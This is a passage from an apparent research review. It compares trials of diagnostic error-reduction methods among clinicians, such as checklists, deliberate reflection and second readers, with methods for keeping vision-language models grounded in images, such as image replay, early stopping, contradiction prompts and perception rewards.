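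A reviewer can easily detect communication errors in a trace by comparing its findings with its conclusion. But the name is misleading, because a radiologist's communication error usually concerns what reaches the doctor who ordered the scan, while a trace is mostly intermediate work. If a radiologist noticed over-inflated lungs and still called the X-ray normal, most reviewers would probably call that a cognitive error.

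Of the clinicians' error categories, the bias labels apply least well to AI models. In one case, GPT-5 first suggested a hip disorder, briefly described features of a malformed thigh bone, which was the correct diagnosis, and then returned to the hip disorder. Datta and colleagues call this anchoring or confirmation bias. The early suggestion may have influenced the final answer, but the model could also have misread the image the same way both times. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to plant the first diagnosis, as experimenters have done with doctors. Reviewing ordinary reasoning traces cannot replace such a test, especially since experts reviewing cases of human error hardly agreed on which biases were present.

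The other bias labels also depend on causes that the text doesn't show. Datta and colleagues attribute GPT-5's frequent diagnoses of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism to the abundance of such cases in public datasets. This is plausible, but they did not measure what was in its training data. They attribute another error to a framing effect. GPT-5 identified two abnormal bone connections in a foot but named only one in its answer, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis. Asking again without that restriction would be an easy way to check.

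Jing and colleagues make a stronger claim about anchoring. They write that models often keep their first hypothesis after contrary evidence, while medical students are better at correcting themselves in cases that unfold over several turns. The scores they report don't support that contrast. The students got 6.0% of those cases right, and ten of the 16 models did better. GPT-5 got 19.5%, higher than the senior physicians' 15.0%.

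## Trials of checklists, structured reports and reflection among clinicians

Researchers have tested several ways to prevent errors when clinicians interpret images or make diagnoses. Some methods have clinicians recheck specific parts of the evidence, such as one interval on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Others have them question their own thinking. Rechecking specific evidence has worked somewhat better, but the gains are usually small and several trials found none. Most participants were students or trainees working on written cases, recordings or images, not doctors treating patients.

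### Lists of possible diagnoses

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, divides diagnostic checklists into two types. Content checklists supply medical knowledge, such as the possible causes of a symptom or the steps for reading an ECG. Process checklists prompt clinicians to review their own reasoning, for example by checking whether they have considered alternatives.

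A list of possible diagnoses is meant to help clinicians who would not otherwise think of the right one. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, and could order up to 30 tests per patient. Some students only gave a final diagnosis. Others also wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered, and some of the students in this second group were given a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis for half the patients, and the researchers warned the students that it might be incomplete.

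| Condition | Considered the right diagnosis | Chose the right diagnosis | Time per case | Confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | not recorded | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Wrote down diagnoses, no list | 69% | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 66% | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

The list helped a lot when it included the correct diagnosis. When it didn't, accuracy was six points lower than with no list, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). Students with the incomplete list were more confident than those who gave only a final diagnosis, but no more accurate. They also took 81 seconds longer per case. They ordered about the same number of tests, so they probably spent most of the extra time thinking and writing.

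Students thought of the right diagnosis about as often with the incomplete list as with no list, but they seem to have chosen it less often. The diagnoses on the list may have looked more plausible simply because they were listed.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how complete a list must be to improve accuracy. If it includes the right diagnosis for a fraction *q* of patients, the expected accuracy is 75*q* + 43(1 − *q*) per cent. When *q* is above about 19%, this exceeds the 49% accuracy of students who gave only a final diagnosis, and when *q* is above about 31%, it also exceeds the 53% accuracy of students who wrote down their own ideas. Even a quite incomplete list could help on average, but any harm would fall mostly on patients with uncommon diseases, which lists are most likely to omit.

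The benefit also depends on the difficulty of the case. Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013), in *Effects of the use of differential diagnosis checklist and general de-biasing checklist*, gave 188 medical students five written cases. According to AHRQ, a list of diagnoses made students more accurate on difficult cases, but checklists made them less accurate on easy ones. A student who has already diagnosed an easy case correctly can't improve on that answer by considering others, but may switch to a wrong one. AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* also describes a 2015 study in which Ely and Graber tested a diagnosis checklist with primary care physicians in practice and found no significant difference.

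### Checklists for reading ECGs

A checklist can also direct attention to parts of the evidence without suggesting a diagnosis. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013) tested such a checklist on 15 cardiology fellows who had been reading ECGs for 8 to 11 years. Its steps included calculating the heart rate, scanning the whole strip to confirm the rhythm and considering each chamber of the heart in turn.

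Each fellow read 12 difficult ECGs, then checked six of those readings without the checklist and the other six with it.

| Second look | Readings with fewer errors | Readings with more errors | Net errors corrected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without checklist | 8 of 89 | 7 of 89 | 3 of 148 (2%) | 35 s |
| With checklist | 19 of 89 | 4 of 89 | 26 of 134 (19%) | 63 s |

When the fellows looked again with the checklist, they improved many more readings than they made worse, but without it, looking again did nearly as much harm as good. Ma and colleagues found a similar balance of harm and good when vision-language models looked again.

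Practice or easier ECGs may have contributed to the improvement, because the fellows always did the checklist round later and on different ECGs. They also spent nearly twice as long on each second look in that round. AHRQ reports 0.39 errors per ECG with the checklist and 1.04 without, but these averages exaggerate the benefit because they combine first readings with second looks. The researchers scored second looks only by the change in errors, and second looks made up half of the checklist readings but only a third of the others.

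Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, asked 16 people to check their readings of 12 ECGs, using the checklist for a random half and a general prompt to be analytic for the rest. Readers corrected an average of 0.27 errors per ECG with the checklist and 0.04 with the general prompt. Eye tracking showed that they also looked more closely at the key parts of the ECG when they used the checklist. Because readers took a second look in both conditions, this is the most direct evidence that specific instructions work better than general ones.

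The benefit was smaller in a broader group. In *Finding and fixing mistakes* (Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2014), 44 clinicians, from medical students to cardiology fellows, used a similar checklist to check ten ECGs each and corrected only 6% of their errors. The study had no comparison group, so some clinicians might have found these errors without the checklist.

Sibbald's group also tested whether clinicians need access to the evidence when they use a checklist. In *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis* (2013), 191 internal medicine residents examined a simulated patient with a heart condition and later checked their diagnosis with a checklist. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, but the checklist helped only residents who could gather more information while using it. This suggests that returning to the evidence matters more than rethinking it from memory. However,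 re-examining the simulated patient did not make residents' reports of the key findings more accurate, so it is unclear how it improved their diagnoses.

### ECG trials that found no benefit

Two later trials found no benefit from content checklists. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, randomly assigned 40 first-year residents and 21 cardiology fellows to a content checklist, a checklist about cognitive biases or no checklist. Each doctor read 20 ECGs, half of which the researchers had designed to mislead. The misleading ECGs caused more errors, but neither checklist significantly improved performance.

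In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 31 paediatricians in the Balearic Islands to read ten children's ECGs with or without a ten-item checklist. Those with the checklist identified 72.5% of the ECGs that showed a risk of sudden cardiac death, compared with 79.2% for those without it. The difference was not significant, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

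Timing may explain the different results. The doctors in both trials used the checklist during their first reading, whereas those in the successful experiments mainly used it to check a finished reading. Sibbald and co-authors argued in their 2014 study that timing matters most. But the 15 cardiology fellows also read six new ECGs using the checklist from the start, and made about 1.1 errors per ECG, compared with 1.6 on their first readings without it. That comparison is weak, since the ECGs were different and the fellows had more practice by then, but it doesn't support the idea that a checklist helps only after a first reading.

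Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest instead that a checklist cannot make up for a lack of expertise. A paediatrician may look at the right interval and still not recognise what is wrong with it. But in the 2014 study, the least experienced clinicians corrected at least as many errors as the experts, so the trials' results conflict on this too.

### Looking at an X-ray in a fixed order

Radiology textbooks often recommend systematic viewing, which means inspecting the parts of an image in a fixed order, such as the windpipe first and the bones last. The aim is to avoid search errors by looking at the whole image.

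Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic viewing in radiology*, tracked the eyes of 11 students, ten residents and nine radiologists as they looked at normal chest X-rays. The radiologists viewed the images in a more consistent order than the students did, but looked at less of each image (50% compared with 63%). They correctly called 91% of the images normal, compared with 75% for the students. Among people with similar experience, those who looked at more of the image were no more accurate. This part of the study could measure only false alarms, not missed abnormalities, because all the X-rays were normal.

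Kok and colleagues then randomly assigned 75 second-year students to learn one of three methods: viewing in a fixed order, covering the whole image in any order, or looking at whatever drew their attention. In a test afterwards, the students taught to cover the whole image did worst, and the other two groups did about equally well. *Teaching systematic viewing to final-year medical students* reports a similar experiment with 60 students, who found more abnormalities after training whether or not it was systematic.

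The likely reason is that a student who looks at every region can still fail to recognise a nodule or mistake it for a blood vessel. In Kundel and Nodine's eye-tracking recordings, readers had looked at most of the nodules they missed. Systematic viewing may be more useful for CT scans, where readers leave more of the lung unsearched. Van De Luecht and Reed cite work on CT in which detection rose from 55% to 91% as readers covered more of the lung, although that is a correlation.

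Checklists may also disrupt a routine that already works. Kok and colleagues cite experiments by Berbaum's group in which radiologists did worse with a systematic checklist. Berbaum's group thought the checklist interfered with the radiologists' established way of viewing images.

### Checklists about one's own thinking

Process checklists target cognitive biases such as premature closure. O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested one called SLOW in an online randomised trial. It prompts clinicians to ask:

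- **S**ure: am I sure, and why?
- **L**ook: what is missing from the data, and does it all fit together?
- **O**pposite: what if the opposite is true?
- **W**orst case: what else could this be?

Participants ranged from medical students to senior doctors and worked through ten cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. Those who used SLOW got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those who did not. The SLOW users took an average of 24.5 minutes in total, compared with 22.7 minutes for the others, but this difference was not significant.

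O'Sullivan and Schofield recruited 300 people for the trial, but so many dropped out that they could analyse only 76, well short of the 168 they had planned. The two groups may therefore no longer have been comparable. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 fewer right answers with SLOW to 0.45 more. If the dropouts did not distort the result, this rules out the gain of one case in ten that the researchers had hoped to find.

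Doctors and students who tried SLOW in separate interviews generally liked it, and many felt that it made them more thoughtful. The trial shows why such impressions are poor evidence. The students in Berlin also became more confident when given a list that did not contain the answer.

Shimizu and colleagues' debiasing checklist did not help with easy or difficult cases, and the one in the 2019 ECG trial didn't help either. AHRQ concludes that most studies of process checklists found no significant effect on accuracy. A question like "What else could this be?" doesn't identify which finding to look at again, and a doctor can't answer it with a diagnosis they have never learned.

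### Structured reports

A structured report builds a checklist into the document the radiologist already has to write. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Why we still miss breast cancers*, recommend structured templates to counter satisfaction of search and lapses of attention. They also advise radiologists to survey the whole mammogram before focusing on the main finding, and to search again afterwards. Their article is a teaching review illustrated with cases, so they do not test how well these methods work.

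A mandatory field in a report can prompt a radiologist to look again at part of an image. Suppose a radiologist finds a broken rib on a chest X-ray, and the software will not accept the report without an entry for the base of each lung. The radiologist may look at the lung bases again before filling in those entries. This could prevent some errors that occur when readers stop searching after a first finding. It might also have helped the New Zealand radiologist whose report left out a lesion at the base of a patient's lung.

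But a radiologist can also write "clear" out of habit, or leave a default entry unchanged, without looking. In an ordinary report, a radiologist who didn't check the lung bases could leave them out, but a mandatory field can turn that omission into an ungrounded claim that looks the same as a real observation. Researchers could measure how often this happens by using eye tracking to check whether the radiologist's gaze reached each region before the entry.

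A field in a structured report would do less to prevent decision errors. A radiologist who has already studied a nodule for three seconds and decided it is a blood vessel will write "clear" and believe it. The checklist in the paediatric ECG trial was much like a structured form, with a tick box for each of ten abnormal findings, and it did not improve accuracy.

### Deliberate reflection

Deliberate reflection is a more demanding procedure, designed to stop doctors from relying too heavily on their first impression. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, describe these steps:

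1. Read the case and give a first diagnosis.
2. Go back to the case and list the findings that support this diagnosis.
3. List the findings that count against it.
4. List the findings that would be expected if it were correct but are absent.
5. Suggest an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4, then do the same for a third.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, might note in step 4 that the patient has no fever. The procedure makes the doctor connect each diagnosis to particular facts in the case, which a general instruction to think carefully does not do.

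*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, a review of research from 2000 to 2016, combined results on guided reflection and found a benefit of 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval, 0.23 to 0.52). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who reflected did better than about 65% of those who did not.

Reflection may also protect doctors from a misleading suggestion. *From Classroom to Clinic* describes an experiment in which 79 residents read written cases that came with a referral diagnosis. Reflection reduced their acceptance of misleading diagnoses from 25.9% to 17.6%. When the suggested diagnosis was correct, reflection raised their accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0%, so it did not simply make them more sceptical of every suggestion.

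Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, tested deliberate reflection with 61 medical students in Brazil, using 12 pictures of skin conditions. The students had 30 seconds to make each first diagnosis. For the next three and a half minutes, one group listed the visual features for and against that diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other did a word-search puzzle. The final diagnosis was right 49.7% of the time in the reflection group and 38.4% in the puzzle group.

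About half of that 11-point difference was there before anyone reflected. The researchers had assigned whole teaching groups in alternation instead of randomising individual students, and the reflection group started with higher accuracy, 46.0% against 40.5%. Its accuracy then rose by 3.8 points, or about half a picture per student, while the other group's fell by 2.1. The difference between these changes was still statistically significant. Putting the picture into words did not seem to harm the students' diagnoses, although describing a face can make eyewitnesses worse at recognising it.

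### When reflection changes a right answer

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) report the clearest negative result in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*. They randomly assigned 186 students in Ireland to diagnose four written cases by first impression, by reflection with two alternative diagnoses, or by reflection with six. Students who gave only their first impression were right 47% of the time, compared with 42% for those who reflected with two alternatives and 41% for those with six. The differences were not significant.

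The students who reflected also recorded their first diagnosis, so the researchers could count changes in both directions. Of 70 changed diagnoses, 30 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the counts show both benefit and harm, which an average can hide. In the experiment that Norman and colleagues described, the residents who could revisit their first diagnoses also gained very little.

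Students in the two reflection groups considered the right diagnosis in 70% and 72% of cases, but made it their final choice far less often. Like the students in Berlin, they often had more trouble choosing the right diagnosis than thinking of it.

The recorded changes in diagnosis don't fully explain the lower final scores. In the group with six alternatives, 14 diagnoses improved and 14 got worse, yet accuracy fell from 45% for first diagnoses to 41% for final ones. Some students may have left the final diagnosis blank, which would count as wrong but wouldn't be a reasoning error.

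Lambe and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of benefit. Students have less experience to draw on than doctors, so they may have analysed the cases before giving a "first impression". The cases were also difficult but not complex, and earlier studies had found that reflection helped mainly with complex cases. Guillain-Barré syndrome was one of the diseases in the experiment, and a student who doesn't know how it presents will probably not list the right findings for it.

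Doctors may not use reflection without prompting, even where it works. Kuhn and colleagues report that their earlier attempt to teach the procedure through experts' worked examples was ineffective.

### Showing readers where they looked

Gaze feedback targets abnormalities that a radiologist looks at but does not report. An eye tracker records the radiologist's gaze during the first reading, and a computer then marks the regions where the gaze rested longest. The radiologist looks at the marked image again. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* calls this perceptual feedback.

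Van De Luecht and Reed report that readers performed 16% better overall on chest X-rays when they took a second look with this feedback. The result is promising for a method aimed at decision errors, but a fair test would also include readers who take a second look without feedback or with random regions marked, since any second look gives readers a chance to correct mistakes.

A one-second cut-off would fail to mark about half of the nodules that radiologists missed in Manning and colleagues' 2006 study. A shorter one would mark more of them, but also much more normal tissue. Feedback can't mark a nodule that the radiologist never looked at, and it doesn't show whether a marked spot is dangerous, so the radiologist still has to judge that from the same image.

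### Independent second readers

A second reader can catch perceptual errors by noticing what the first reader missed, and cognitive errors by interpreting a finding differently. At Chotai and colleagues' institution, two people independently read every screening mammogram. In one case, the first reader did not report a subtle distortion in a 41-year-old woman's breast, but the second reader did, and a biopsy found cancer. We can't estimate from such cases how often a second reader catches an error.

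The benefit depends on whether the two readers miss the same cancers. If each misses 20% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%. But suppose that 10% of cancers are too subtle for either reader to find, and that each reader independently misses about 11% of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but both miss about 11%. False alarms may also increase if either reader can recall a woman for further tests.

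The second reader should also form an opinion before seeing the first report, because relying on an earlier report can lead to missed findings, as it did in Kim and Mansfield's case review. Chotai and colleagues similarly advise radiologists to look at an image before reading previous reports.

They also suggest using AI as a second reader. In one of their cases, a radiologist had called a mammogram normal on a busy day, and a computer program later marked an area with a 38% likelihood of cancer, which turned out to be an invasive tumour. As with the human second readers, we can learn little from one successful case about how many cancers the program would miss or how many false alarms it would cause.

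### Specific prompts compared with general advice

Directing clinicians to specific findings seems to work better than telling them to slow down, which made almost no difference among the Canadian residents. The 2015 ECG experiment supports this most directly. Lambe and colleagues also cite a review concluding that reflection helps most when it directs attention to the evidence in the case.

Specific prompts can still fail, though. Telling students to look at every part of an X-ray did not help them, and full-coverage training seemed to make them worse. Deliberate reflection, which also refers to particular findings, failed in Lambe and colleagues' trial. A prompt probably has to address the reason for the error. A reminder to check an interval can help a cardiologist who forgot to, but it will not help a student who doesn't know what the interval means.

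Some methods also work by supplying information. The large gain in Berlin came from a list that contained the answer, so we can learn little from it about whether returning to the evidence is useful. The ECG checklists are better evidence on that question because they listed where to look without naming a disease.

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 studies with 2,732 participants. The tools improved accuracy by an average of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval, 0.10 to 0.29) after the reviewers excluded three studies that included training. By the same bell-curve calculation as for reflection, the average person using such a tool would do better than about 58% of those without one.

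The reviewers found no significant differences between subgroups of studies and could not identify any factor that led to larger improvements. Some tools may still work better than others, because differences between small groups of studies are hard to detect. But the evidence favouring specific prompts over general ones comes largely from a few small experiments. The two most favourable ECG experiments had 15 and 16 participants and came from the same research group, whose larger trial in 2019 found no benefit.

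## Trials of methods that keep models grounded

Researchers have tried to keep models grounded by showing them the image again, stopping their reasoning early, pointing out contradictions in their reasoning traces and training them to read images more accurately. Most of these methods raised average accuracy by one to five percentage points. Prompting a model to look again without giving a reason helped least.

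Nearly all the results come from open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models are much weaker than the leading commercial ones. Most of the methods add text inside a reasoning trace, use the model's hidden states or retrain the model, and outsiders can do these things only with open weights.

### Showing the image again

Tian and colleagues tried two simple remedies on VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, both with 7 billion parameters. They interrupted each reasoning trace at four roughly evenly spaced points to insert either a smaller copy of the picture (image replay) or a sentence such as "I have to look back" (look-back prompts). The table gives average accuracy over ten benchmarks.

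| Model | No remedy | Look-back prompts | Image replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | 51.7% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Vision-R1 | 53.4% | 54.0% | 54.7% |

Both remedies helped both models on all ten benchmarks, though the gains were small. Tian and colleagues conclude that models reason worse because they lose track of the image.

The comparison between the two remedies doesn't isolate the effect of showing the picture again. The researchers inserted the picture as a user's message but put the look-back sentence in the model's own response, and a user's request to check again works much better than the model's own. Replay may therefore have done better partly because a user seemed to interrupt. Sending the look-back sentence as a user's message, without the picture, would test this.

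Replay also makes the input longer. If the smaller picture takes 250 tokens, four copies add 1,000 tokens to traces that average fewer than 300.

### Cropping and zooming

A cropping tool can give the model detail that it didn't have at the start, which replay can't do. The model writes a request for part of the picture, and a program cuts that part out of the original, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input. A street sign that took up two image tokens might then take up two hundred.

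Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect to Inform*, list scores for several 7-billion-parameter models on V*-Bench, a set of questions about small details in high-resolution pictures. Three models that use visual tools, DyFo, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, scored between 81.2% and 82.2%, compared with 76.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without tools.

This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models differ in training as well as in their tools. A larger Qwen2.5-VL, with 32 billion parameters, also scored 81.2% without tools. Models with tools don't do better on every task either. On MathVerse, Thyme scored 39.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.2%, although scores collected from different papers may reflect different test settings.

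A fairer test would give one model the same questions with and without the tool. It would also need to measure how often the model crops the wrong part, because a sharp picture of the wrong sign could make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Stopping when the model can already answer

Xu and colleagues trained a small detector to predict whether a model could already answer correctly. They first cut recorded traces every 256 tokens, asked for an answer at each cut and noted whether it was right. The detector learned to predict this from the model's current hidden state, the change since the previous check and the length of the trace so far.

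The detector runs every 256 tokens. When its prediction passes a threshold, the program ends the reasoning and adds "Therefore, the answer is". The researchers chose the threshold that saved the most tokens while lowering accuracy by at most half a percentage point on a separate set of questions.

Across the four models, this reduced reasoning by 79% on MMStar and 75% on RealWorldQA. Average accuracy rose from 61.7% to 64.8% on MMStar and from 66.0% to 69.3% on RealWorldQA.

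| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Questions | Net change in right answers from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | Finished | 5,251 | −149 |
| MMStar | Ran out of tokens | 749 | +337 |
| RealWorldQA | Finished | 2,836 | −9 |
| RealWorldQA | Ran out of tokens | 224 | +110 |

The whole gain came from questions on which the model would otherwise have run out of tokens. Stopping early lowered accuracy on the other questions, by 2.8 points on MMStar and 0.3 points on RealWorldQA. The method saves computation and leaves fewer questions unanswered, but it probably doesn't remedy drift.

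Gemma-4-12B is a possible exception. On RealWorldQA, it gained a net 42 right answers on the 749 questions where its full reasoning finished. Missing answers can't explain most of that gain, because full reasoning left only 25 answers missing on the whole benchmark. Its smaller gain on MMStar may just reflect fewer missing answers, because at least 111 of its finished traces there had no usable answer.

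The detector may also be more complicated than necessary. With Qwen3.5-4B, it ended the reasoning at the first check on 94.7% of MMStar questions, so a fixed limit of 256 tokens would have given nearly the same results. A developer who cares only about accuracy could let the model reason to its limit and then force an answer, which would recover some of the missing answers without interrupting traces that would have finished.

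Xu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each model and benchmark, using questions with known answers. A hospital or company would need similar questions for its own task, and the detector might stop the model's reasoning at the wrong time if the questions later changed.

### Pointing out contradictions

PINC, the method that Ma and colleagues built to deal with conflicting statements in a trace, has four steps:

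- **Pause:** the model finishes its reasoning, but the program holds back the answer.
- **Inspect:** a small language model searches the trace for conflicting statements about the picture, and another identifies the object and detail in dispute.
- **Notify:** if there is a conflict, the program adds a sentence saying that the model's clues about that detail do not agree.
- **Continue:** the model reasons further and gives a new answer.

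The two small models process only text. Ma and colleagues trained them on traces that Claude Opus 5.5 had written about 1,000 imaginary scenes, some with contradictions added. The detector flagged 95.8% of traces that contained a conflict and 4.8% of those that did not.

Ma and colleagues compared PINC with two simpler methods, a generic hint and majority voting, on four open-weight models. The hint told the model to check whether its clues conflicted, even when they didn't. Majority voting took the most common answer from three separate traces. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, separately for questions on which the model had contradicted itself in an earlier analysis and for the rest.

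| Method | Questions with an earlier conflict | Other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic hint | +3.1 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Majority voting | +2.5 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| PINC | +8.4 | +1.2 | +4.1 |

The generic hint did harm when there was nothing to correct, which cancelled most of its benefit. PINC avoids most of that harm by leaving traces alone unless it detects a conflict. It adds 9–13% more tokens and 2 to 3.5 seconds per question, whereas majority voting triples the amount of text.

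A further test, on two of the models and two of the benchmarks, measured the effect of each part of the message on the questions with an earlier conflict. Asking the model to look at the disputed detail again, without mentioning a conflict, raised accuracy by only 1.2 to 1.8 points. Saying that there was a conflict, without naming the detail, raised it by 6.3 to 8.3 points, and doing both raised it by 9.7 to 13.2 points. Look-back prompts may therefore raise accuracy so little because they don't indicate that what the model has written could be wrong.

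PINC can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. If a trace always describes a left-pointing sign as pointing right, it contains no conflict to detect. The better answers also don't prove that the model looked at the picture after the message. It might have reread its own text and chosen the statement that better fitted the rest. Swapping the picture just before the message would distinguish these explanations.

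### Steering the choice of words

Another approach changes the reasoning as the model writes it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) divided the reasoning traces of R1-Onevision-7B into ordinary steps and associative ones, in which the model goes beyond what is in the image. Invented content was about five times as common in the associative steps. Part of that difference may be circular, because people are more likely to call a step associative if it mentions something that isn't in the image.

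Their method gives each possible next word a score *E* between 0 and 1, called visual entropy. The score is low when a few parts of the picture point strongly to the word, and high when its support is spread thinly over the whole picture. If the word that the model is about to write has a score above a threshold, the program adjusts the probabilities of all the candidates:

new weight = old probability × exp(−*α* × *E*)

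Here *α* sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and the model gives "bus" a probability of 50% and "truck" 40%. If "bus" has a score of 0.9 and "truck" 0.3, their new weights are 0.32 and 0.34, so "truck" becomes the more likely word.

On GRIT-3B, a small open model, the share of image descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 23.8% to 16.0%. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present rose by about two to three points. The program can do most of its calculations before the model starts writing, so the method adds little time. But a model can also avoid inventing objects by mentioning fewer of them, and the share of descriptions with an invented object doesn't count what the descriptions leave out.

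### Rewarding accurate perception during training

Tian and colleagues also developed a training method, Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), which is meant to stop the model losing track of the image in the first place. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 writes 20 short claims about each training picture, half of them false. It doesn't see the question, so the claims are hard to judge from the model's reasoning alone.
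2. The model attempts the question five times.
3. The program cuts each trace at 20 random points. At each cut, it adds one of the claims and has the model answer yes or no. These checks are separate from the trace, so they don't interrupt the reasoning itself.
4. The program combines the results into a perception reward and adds it to the usual rewards for a right answer and the correct format.

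Let *s*ₖ be 1 if the model judges claim *k* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let *a*ₖ be the position of the cut and *T* the length of the trace. Later checks count for more:

*w*ₖ = exp(*β* × *a*ₖ / *T*)

perception reward = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

total reward = accuracy reward + format reward + *γ* × perception reward

The perception reward counts only if the final answer is right. Without this condition, the model could earn the reward by writing very short traces that don't solve the problem. Tian and colleagues set *β* to 1.5 and *γ* to 0.1.

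Here is an example with two traces of 200 tokens and three checks instead of 20.

| Position of check | Weight | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.35 | right | wrong |
| 100 | 2.12 | right | right |
| 180 | 3.86 | wrong | right |
| Perception reward | | 0.47 | 0.82 |

Both traces have two correct judgments, but trace B earns more because its mistake came early. Suppose a right answer and the correct format earn 1 each. If both final answers are right, trace A earns 2.047 in total and trace B earns 2.082. If both are wrong, each trace earns 1.

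Even a difference of 0.035 can affect training, because training subtracts the average reward for the five attempts from each reward and divides by their spread. When all five answers are right, only the perception reward separates them, and the division turns a small difference into a full-sized training signal.

### What VAPO gained and why

The best comparison is between two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Tian and colleagues trained on the same questions, one with the perception reward and one without. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks was 55.9% with the reward and 51.5% without it. The reward added 28 minutes to almost 19 hours of training, and preparing the claims took another 38 minutes. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, the reward raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 64.9% to 68.8%.

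These gains are large for so little extra computation, but they don't bring a small model close to the frontier. GPT-5-Thinking, which is no longer one of the strongest models, averaged 75.6% on the same ten benchmarks as the 7-billion-parameter model. It is unclear whether the reward would help a much stronger model, since such a model may make fewer of the mistakes that the reward corrects.

Several further tests help to explain the gains:

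- When Tian and colleagues rewarded the model for giving the image a larger share of its attention instead, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 51.8%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training and 56.0% for VAPO. The reward has to depend on what the model gets right about the picture.
- In a smaller experiment, adding the claims to the training data as ordinary questions raised accuracy by 0.3 points, while using the same number of claims as checks during reasoning raised it by 2.0 points. Extra practice with simple visual questions therefore explains little of the gain.
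- The model could also write its own claims. That version averaged 51.9%, against 52.5% with claims from GPT-5 and 49.0% with ordinary training, so the method doesn't depend on a stronger model.

Tian and colleagues believe that VAPO works because it stops models from forgetting the image late in a trace. Giving later checks more weight raised average accuracy from 53.8% with equal weights to 55.9%. After training, the model also judged about 90% of the claims correctly, with no decline towards the end of its traces, but it had practised this same test during training.

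Other results suggest that VAPO mostly improves perception in general. When Tian and colleagues raised the number of checks per trace from 1 to 20, accuracy rose by 4.5 points on questions with long traces and 4.8 points on those with short ones. Long traces should have benefited most if VAPO worked mainly by preventing late forgetting.

The position of the checks also mattered less than the theory suggests. In the smaller experiment, placing all the checks in the first 60% of the trace improved on ordinary training by 2.8 points, compared with 3.4 points when they were all in the last 60%.

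VAPO's benefits also extended beyond detailed or misleading pictures. It scored an average of 5.0 points higher than the matched model on the six mathematics and logic benchmarks and 3.5 points higher on the four general ones. The first gain makes sense because a model can't solve a geometry problem if it misreads the diagram, and one of the six benchmarks presents the whole question as a picture.

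The simpler remedies added almost nothing once a model had been trained with VAPO. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 56.0% with VAPO alone, 56.1% with look-back prompts added and 55.8% with image replay added.

### Rewarding reflection

Lv, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to re-examine a picture in a separate "reflection" after its first round of reasoning. To make training examples, they gave the model a picture and its own earlier reasoning, then had it write a reflection that added details, corrected a mistake or confirmed a reading. They kept only the examples that ended in a correct answer.

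Training on these examples taught the model the format more reliably than the behaviour. At this stage, it still fairly often wrote reflections that only reworded what it had already written. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

total reward = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × reflection + 0.4 × format

Accuracy and reflection are each 0 or 1, and format is 0 or a penalty. After this training, reflections that added nothing almost disappeared.

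Unlike VAPO's reward, the reflection reward could go to an invented detail as easily as a real one. A text-only language model decides whether a reflection adds new visual information, but it can't check whether that information is true. A reflection can also earn 0.4 when the final answer is wrong, whereas VAPO gives no credit for perception in that case.

Accuracy still rose, from 76.4% to about 84% on V*-Bench, slightly higher than for the three tool-using models, and from 49.2% to 53.1% on MathVerse. The lead over those models is weak evidence that reflection works better than cropping, because V*-Bench has only 191 questions and a gap of 1.6 points is three questions. The training data also included questions from the V* project, which may have helped on that benchmark in particular.

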